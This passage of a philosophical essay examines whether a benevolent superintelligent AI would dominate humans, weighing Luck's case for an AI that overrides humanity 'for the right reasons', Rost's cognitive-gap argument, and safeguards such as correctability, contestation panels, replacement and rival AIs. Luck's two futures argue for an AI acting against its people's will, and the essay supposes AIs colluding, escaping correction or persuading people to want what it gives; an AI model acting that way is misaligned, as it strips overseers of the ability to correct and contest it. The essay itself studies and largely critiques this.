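Luck finds some encouragement in Pettit's own work. In 1997, after describing how a republic should protect people from one another and from the state, Pettit wondered whether his proposals were unattainable, and whether perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain such a regime. Luck takes this as a hint that Pettit might trust a god or a machine with power more readily than Sparrow does, though he allows that it may be only a rhetorical device. It probably is, since Pettit was worrying that ordinary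 people lack the character to keep a republic going. A republic of incorruptible machines would show that machines could govern themselves without domination, but it would not make humans free under a machine they could not remove.

In *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*, a short reply to Luck in the same journal, Polychronis Koutsakis and Despoina Giannakaki (2024) call his approach "highly problematic" if we understand how a super-AI works and "even more problematic if we don't". The second claim is easy to defend. Philosophers can say what a perfectly good God would do because they have defined God as perfectly good. Nobody can make an AI good by definition, and people who did not understand how it worked would have little basis for comparing it with God. Luck could answer that he is discussing only what would follow if an AI were good enough, and he says he is not particularly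 confident that a friendly AI would be.

### Luck's two futures

If God and the AI both dominate people, a pro-theist has to give up another part of the argument. Luck suggests giving up the first premise and imagines two futures to show why.

In both, people build a friendly super-AI and use it to create technologies that transform humanity. Despite the AI's efforts, these technologies make people decadent. They begin to fear that other civilisations might threaten their life of luxury, so they plan to attack any that has a super-AI or is close to having one.

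In the first future, the AI cannot act against human interests. Humanity carries out its plan and eventually destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against human interests when appropriate, and it stops the attack before it begins.

Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, although only the second AI dominates people. He concludes that we should want an AI that never acts against our interests *for the wrong reasons*, rather than one that never acts against them. He says in a press release, Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI* (2024), that "[p]erhaps we should not want to be completely free."

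Luck thinks we should want "optimal" freedom rather than maximal freedom. An AI that aimed at it would leave people as free as possible while keeping the ability to interfere when that was right. It would not step in at every wrong. Luck thinks it would be a mistake to stop a parent who scolds a child slightly too harshly, because interfering would do more harm than good, but right to stop a parent who burns a child with a cigarette. He also cites Gheaus's view that parents should keep some dominating power over their children, though he does not claim that adults are like children.

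The example shows that freedom from domination is not the only thing that matters. Sparrow need not disagree, since he already allows that people might sometimes have to give it up. We can also keep Luck's first premise, that we should want to be free, if we treat freedom as one good among several. But it does not follow from that premise that we should want to avoid all domination, whatever the consequences.

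It is less clear that we should want anyone to have *arbitrary* power. Luck says that if people can stop a terrorist group only by interfering in ways its members cannot control, arguably somebody should dominate them. But police officers interfere with terrorists all the time under laws that bind the police too. In a decent republic a terrorist can challenge his arrest in court, so the police can stop him without dominating him.

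Luck can answer this well, because in his story all of humanity has gone wrong. A court or parliament that answered only to humans would approve the attack, so only someone whom humans cannot overrule could stop it. The hens have the same problem with the law on egg farming, which only humans write and enforce.

But the two futures leave out other arrangements. The civilisations under threat might share control of the AI with humanity. It could then stop an attack, but it would have to answer to both sides for doing so. Humans could not veto its decision, but the AI would not be free to do as it liked. Moreover, in the first future humanity ends up dominating or killing everyone else, so a republican who cares about the aliens' freedom has as much reason as anyone to prefer the second.

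### Who decides what the right reasons are?

Luck's AI may overrule people only for the right reasons, and somebody has to judge whether its reasons are right. If humans make that judgement and can enforce it, they control the AI's power and it does not dominate them. But they could then stop the AI from preventing an atrocity of their own, which is what it was given the power to do. If the AI makes the judgement, people depend on its will again, as Sparrow says. Luck might reply that the right reasons are right whoever judges them. Even if so, someone has to apply them, and in his second future the AI does.

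Readers of the story can easily miss this difficulty because nobody has corrupted them, and they can all see that exterminating peaceful civilisations is wrong. The decadent humans in the story would think their AI had betrayed them, and they would have the same evidence whether it was saving the galaxy or had malfunctioned.

Suppose a friendly AI became convinced that killing healthy hens was a grave wrong, and closed every egg farm in the world overnight. Some readers would think it had stopped an atrocity. But most people eat eggs, and many of them would think a machine had imposed its morality on them. Under Luck's principle, the AI should interfere if this is right and worth the loss of freedom, but the people it overruled would disagree about exactly that. Luck says such borderlines would be much clearer to a super-AI than to us. Perhaps they would, but people who could not see what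 it saw would have to take its word.

Authorising an AI in advance would not let it restrain future humans while leaving them free. Present-day humans, fearing what their descendants might become, could instruct an AI to stop those descendants from ever attacking anyone. But when Andrea gives Bob her key, she authorises him to restrain only herself, and she can have the key back on twenty-four hours' notice. If the descendants could cancel the instruction, they would do so before attacking and it would not stop them, and if they could not, they would be living under someone else's decision.

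Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, raises a similar problem through theories of government. Rost argues that these theories have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Citizens may know less about interest rates than their central bank does, but legislators can hire economists, see whether inflation is on target and replace the bank's leaders. Under a superintelligent ruler, people might simultaneously lose the ability to judge its reasons, assess its results and contest its decisions, because each depends on being able to evaluate what the ruler does.

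Rost distinguishes two reasons why people might not understand an AI's decision. The decision may be opaque, because people lack the tools to see how the AI reached it, though better research might provide those tools. Or it may be incomprehensible, because a human mind couldn't follow the reasoning even if all of it were visible. Better tools would help people check for Luck's right reasons only in the first case.

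People might still trust the AI because of its record, as they trust central banks and public health authorities whose methods they don't follow. Rost sees this as the most promising route to legitimate authority for an AI, but points out that it works only if people can still judge the record for themselves. A superintelligent AI might change the world so much that nobody could say how things would have gone without it. It could also anticipate and influence the measures people used to judge it. Its record would still be some evidence, since people would notice if famine and war ended, but they might not notice what they had lost or what the AI had taught them to stop wanting.

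Rost also concludes that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent ruler would dominate people who could not effectively contest its decisions. Republicans usually respond to domination by reforming an institution, but here the power would come from the gap in ability. One could object that Rost's tests guarantee this result, because they require people to understand something defined as beyond human understanding. Rost replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions, with central banks doing fairly well on accountability and a sentencing algorithm doing badly on legitimacy. That shows that some institutions can pass the tests, but not that a superintelligence could. Rost's better reply is that such a failure may reveal a limit of the theory as well as a fault in the arrangement. Pettit developed his idea of contestation for people dealing with other people, and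 he may need a different one here.

Luck can still insist that if an AI overruled people only when it should, the result might be better than anything they could manage alone. This is hard to deny, because he has specified that the AI judges correctly when to overrule them. But the people living under it would need some way to know that they had that AI and not one that was mistaken or only persuasive.

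### Accepting one argument without the other

Sparrow's argument about humans depends on only three claims: that arbitrary power makes people unfree even when it is unused, that people have a strong interest in being free of such power, and that a friendly AI would have it. Sparrow also believes that pets are enslaved, and he says that an owner who gives a pet the run of the house has not made it free. But his conclusion about humans does not depend on this, because the three claims would be just as plausible if every dog were free or if freedom meant nothing to dogs.

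The argument is easier to make about humans than about animals. Unlike a spaniel, people living under an AI would probably know about its power, and even if the AI hid it, they could learn the truth and object, as Truman Burbank did. Cochrane thinks liberty is good in itself only for beings that can revise their own idea of a good life, so he could share Sparrow's horror at humans being kept like spaniels while finding nothing wrong in itself with owning a well-treated spaniel.

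Humans would still pass Cochrane's test even if an AI were as far above them as they are above dogs, and regarded their plans as people regard a dog's interest in a smell, because the test does not compare one mind with another. A woman who decides to give up the law and become a gardener has revised her idea of a good life, even if something much cleverer is watching. The AI's greater intelligence is a problem for people who defend keeping pets simply because humans are more intelligent, since they would have to let a superintelligent AI use the same defence for keeping humans.

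Someone could also object to keeping pets but not to a friendly AI. Two of Healey and Pepper's main complaints about pet keeping are that people create animals' dependence and that they use their power over animals for human purposes. Both complaints would be much weaker against an AI that had not caused humans' dependence, because they became dependent through their own choices, and that looked after them entirely for their sake. Healey and Pepper could still object that the AI set back people's interest in running their own lives.

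The table compares four views. Only Sparrow applies his view to AI, so for the other three, the last column gives what they seem to imply.

| View | A well-kept pet | Humans under a friendly AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | Unfree | Unfree, which is a strong reason not to build the AI |
| Cochrane | Unfree, but no worse off for that alone | Unfree and worse off for it |
| Healey and Pepper | Has complaints about her dependence and about the purposes her owners' power serves | May lack both complaints, if the AI did not cause their dependence and acts only for their sake |
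| Carter and Kramer | Loses almost no freedom through powers that her owners will almost certainly never use | Lose almost no freedom through powers that the AI will almost certainly never use |

The last row shows the limit of this independence. In their republican form, both arguments assume that power over someone makes them unfree even if it is never used. If Carter and Kramer are right to reject that premise, neither the spaniel nor the humans can be called unfree on that ground. The humans would still have reason to ask how anyone could be so sure that the AI would never use its power.

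A critic of pet keeping also can't simply appeal to people's horror at Minsky's remark. Most adults would hate to spend their lives in a playpen, but that is weak evidence that a playpen is bad for a baby. When people recoil from the thought of being a pet, they imagine a pet who, unlike a spaniel, has a person's memories and ambitions and knows what a pet is.

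## What would stop an AI's care from being domination

In November 2026, leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever hand decisions to a superintelligent AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, expect humanity to hand authority to such systems and think that in many cases it should. They reason that once an AI can cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but would often want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

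Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future". Neither named Anthropic. Elon Musk repeated his prediction that superintelligence would leave the human race "like pet Labradors".

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. According to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy and said a ruler's efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination. Axios stood by its report.

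A republican could have given Amodei's answer, and Altman and Wang largely agree with him in their stated positions. Some observers doubt that this agreement means much. Williams (2026) thinks Amodei's writing reasonably suggests that he supports a handover (*Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*). Mowshowitz (2026) thinks most AI companies know a handover is a bad solution but have no better one (*Being Against Handoverism*). Mowshowitz's doubt matters more for freedom, because an AI could come to dominate people without anyone planning it.

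### Tasks that people can take back

Amodei distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Republicans can accept this distinction, but they would base it on who can take the decision back, regardless of how important the decision is. A passenger in a driverless car chooses the destination and can get out, and the authorities can order the whole fleet off the road. The car may make life-or-death decisions at every junction, but like Bob with Andrea's key, it has its power on terms that other people set and can cancel.

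An AI that decided everyone's income would be different. Mills notes that in a 2024 essay Amodei described a possible economy in which AI systems share out resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans", perhaps on principles derived from human values. People would have good reason to behave as the AI liked. Unless they could vote to change the principles and appeal against particular awards, the AI would be ruling them, however generously, rather than administering their policy.

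People who hand tasks to an AI can also gradually come to be ruled by it. Suppose a city lets an AI run its traffic lights, then its ambulances, then its water supply. The council keeps the right to cancel the contract at any time, but after twenty years nobody on its staff knows how to work the pumps, so it can't take the job back. Rost argues that if an AI were better than people at everything, there would be constant pressure to give it more to do.

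Consent would not solve the problem either. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose its own direction once people were satisfied that it fully shared their values. They might ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity would come in. A worldwide vote would make the handover fairer, but voters and their descendants would stay free only if they could later cancel it.

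### What each safeguard would achieve

Sparrow doubts that anyone could build an AI that could not want to harm people, and even that AI might overrule them for their own good. An AI that always accepted correction and shutdown would do more for freedom, because people would have the final say. Rost sees a paradox in this, since a superintelligence would be accepting limits it could overcome. It might accept them because it valued being correctable, but giving an AI the right values is the original problem, and a republican would add that the AI might stop valuing correction. Alternatively, its design might make escape impossible, but nobody has shown how to do that for so capable a system.

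Rules protect against domination better on Lovett's account than on Pettit's. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) summarises Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram's argument that government by algorithm could reduce domination, partly because an algorithm applies the law without discretion and is never hungry or proud. In a benefits office run this way, applicants would not have to win the clerk's favour. But if they had no say in the rules, they would be in the same position as black South Africans in Blunt's idealised apartheid. Something would also have to enforce the rules against the AI, because a superintelligence that followed published rules only out of respect for them would still be a kind master, though a predictable one.

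AI companies are also asking their models to use more judgement. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic trains Claude on a document that explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, because it thinks more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. That is sensible, since no rulebook is complete, but judgement is a form of discretion, which Lovett's rules are supposed to limit.

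On Pettit's account, people must be able to challenge a decision and get it changed. For example, an AI that shares out a region's water might publish each plan a month in advance, and a panel of residents could block any plan. Rost says that people must be able to use such an override with the abilities they have. The panel could meet this condition even if no human could follow the AI's reasoning, because it could refuse a plan simply for not understanding it. The AI's power would then be "hostage to reason", in Sparrow's phrase. The residents would sometimes turn down an excellent plan, and a republican has to accept that.

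A right to be heard would not be enough to stop an AI's care from being domination, because an AI that only had to reconsider its decisions would keep all its power. National parliaments in the European Union have a similar right. They can object that a proposed law should be left to member states, and if enough of them do, the European Commission must review the proposal. In 2012 twelve parliaments objected to a proposal on collective action by workers, and the Commission withdrew it. But the Commission could have kept the proposal, and the reason it gave for the withdrawal was that member governments did not support the proposal.

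The panel must also be able to act before the AI does damage, because nobody can reverse a death or refill a drained aquifer in time for the harvest. It needs to know what the AI is doing as well, but the UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee.

People might also keep the power to replace the AI. Rost compares this with the Roman practice of appointing a dictator for up to six months in an emergency. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and then resigned. Rost says this worked because a dictator was not vastly more capable than other Romans, who expected him to step down and could make him suffer if he refused. To have similar power over an AI, people would need to be able to manage without it. The city would have to keep paying engineers who could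 run the pumps, even if it never needed them.

The power to replace an AI is not enough by itself to prevent domination. A slave who could choose a new master every January would probably get better treatment, because masters would compete for him, but he would still have a master all year. People would also need a way to contest the AI's decisions between replacements.

Several AIs might check one another. Rost analyses only a single AI but allows that several with different goals could reduce the problem of domination. Simpson's example of a slave with three masters shows the danger. If the AIs could count on one another's help, they could dominate people together, and copies of the same model might predict one another well, which would make this easier. If they stayed rivals, people would depend on a balance of power that they did not control. It would be better if no AI could act without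 people's agreement and each had a reason to expose the others' mistakes, because their rivalry would then help people contest decisions.

### The argument from incapacity

These safeguards work only if people can contest what an AI does. Allen and von Essen think unchosen proxies can represent animals without dominating them, because animals cannot contest decisions themselves. A superintelligence could make the same argument about us. It might claim that we understand its plans no better than hens understand egg regulations, and appoint a second, kindly AI to speak for us.

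Whether this argument works depends on what kind of capacity contestation requires. It may have a fixed threshold, so that anyone who can do certain things has it, even if others do them better. Or it may be relative, so that people lose it when someone else gets far enough ahead of them.

Allen and von Essen's reasons suggest a threshold. They say that non-domination requires those who receive rights to be able to challenge those who assign them. To do this, people must know that someone has power over them, have a view about how it affects them, and be able to raise an objection with somebody who can act on it. A hen cannot do this in a court or a parliament, and she still couldn't if farmers were less intelligent. Most human adults can do it, and they still could if something far more intelligent than them arrived.

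The comparative view also has consequences few people would accept. If a large enough gap in ability removed the right to object, surgeons could overrule their patients, and a village of geniuses could appoint guardians for the village next door. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to assume that knowing best gives someone the right to rule. Rost also describes a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consult a program that predicted reoffending, with warnings about its limits, but could not let it determine a sentence.

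The threshold view protects people less than it appears to, because different decisions require different abilities. Someone who can contest a speed limit may be unable to assess an AI's plan for the world's banks. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. They would then fall below the threshold for many public decisions, even if they were as intelligent as before, because AI had made those decisions harder.

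Even so, they would not be in the hen's position. They could object to no longer understanding public affairs, and an AI that had made those affairs incomprehensible could hardly use their lack of understanding to justify its rule. They could also choose proxies, instruct them and dismiss them for bad results, as clients do with lawyers whose arguments they can't follow. Some of the proxies might be AIs. If the ruling AI insisted on choosing the proxies itself, it would repeat the fault in the version of apartheid where only whites could choose black people's representatives.

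The argument would be much stronger if people could no longer tell when an arrangement was bad for them. A very persuasive AI might cause this by teaching them to want whatever it gave them, but then it would have created the incapacity that was supposed to justify its power.

### Who the master would be

Someone has to hold the powers that these safeguards take from the AI. *The Enlightened Absolutists* describes three possible dictators: the person who controls the company that controls the AI, a government, and the AI itself. Only the third case requires an AI with goals of its own.

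Sparks and Jayaram argue that algorithms cannot dominate anyone because they have no will. That may be true of a program that only sorts loan applications, but it is less plausible for an AI that pursues goals as circumstances change, which Pettit's account would count as an agent. An agent can still serve someone else's purposes, as a bailiff does. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that refuses to use gendered language in an email because of how its makers trained it. If this is coercion, the main coercer is whoever set the constraint, and the chatbot is only the means.

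Making an AI obedient could therefore make the problem worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers an AI that is powerful enough to dominate humanity but pursues only human goals. If a few people controlled it, they would have more power than anyone has ever had. If many people had access to it, any of them might try to subjugate the rest. The table shows who could still have unchecked power under each safeguard.

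| Safeguard | Who could still have unchecked power |
|---|---|
| An AI that cannot want to harm people | Whoever defined harm, and anyone able to alter the design |
| An AI bound by rules | Whoever writes the rules |
| Power to contest and reverse its decisions | Whoever hears the objections, unless people can challenge them too |
| Power to replace it | Whoever chooses and owns the replacement |
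| Several AIs that check one another | The AIs if they cooperate, or their owners if they collude |

Hamilton argues that companies already dominate people through the algorithms that select advertisements and social media posts. One example is a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window, because advertisements on other devices might spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he changes his behaviour because of a system he cannot control. This is a weak case of domination, because spoiling the surprise would be an accident and, as Hamilton also says, interference has to be intentional.

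Hamilton's political examples are stronger. When Myanmar's military used Facebook to incite hatred against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, the company had to decide whether to allow the posts, and the victims had no power over its decision. In the United States, OpenAI stopped a man from running a chatbot as a candidate for mayor by cutting off his access to its service. A private company was deciding who could stand for office, though its decision may have been wise. Hamilton attributes the power sometimes to algorithms and sometimes to the companies behind them, but in both of these cases the company made the decision.

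Hamilton argues that closing a social media account gives people little protection, because avoiding data collection would mean giving up most of the internet, and other people's use of social media still affects elections. Recent research has eased some fears about how much recommendation algorithms influence users. Hamilton replies that the power to influence users is enough for domination, whereas Carter and Kramer would take the same research as a reason to worry less. Hamilton wants users to have more control over what algorithms recommend, but puts more weight on institutions above the national level, like those of the European Union, that could hold the companies to account, because the companies operate across borders.

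The AI companies' documents mostly concern their control over their models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes itself as the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude, and warns that Claude may not always live up to it. A spokesperson told Axios that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. OpenAI's revised Model Spec directs the company's models to serve what people value, subject to human oversight and within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. A model that followed either document perfectly would be under human control, but employees of the company that made it would have the most control. Its users could complain or, like the slave who could choose a new master every January, switch to another model.

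Some of these companies' leaders have asked for outside checks. Amodei wants AI to answer to democratic processes, and Altman told the United Nations Security Council in September that powerful AI should be under international oversight. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, discusses how people can keep control of their institutions in *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay that gives his own views, not the company's. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that, in the lecture on which he based the essay, he said people in the industry expect AI to take over governments and companies because they think this is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

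Outside checks would reduce the companies' power only if the institutions applying them stayed independent. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that legislators can use AI to hear from more of their constituents, or to write the policies of party leaders and powerful interest groups into law. In the second case, voters could still remove their representatives but would have less control over the laws meant to restrain the AI and its owners.
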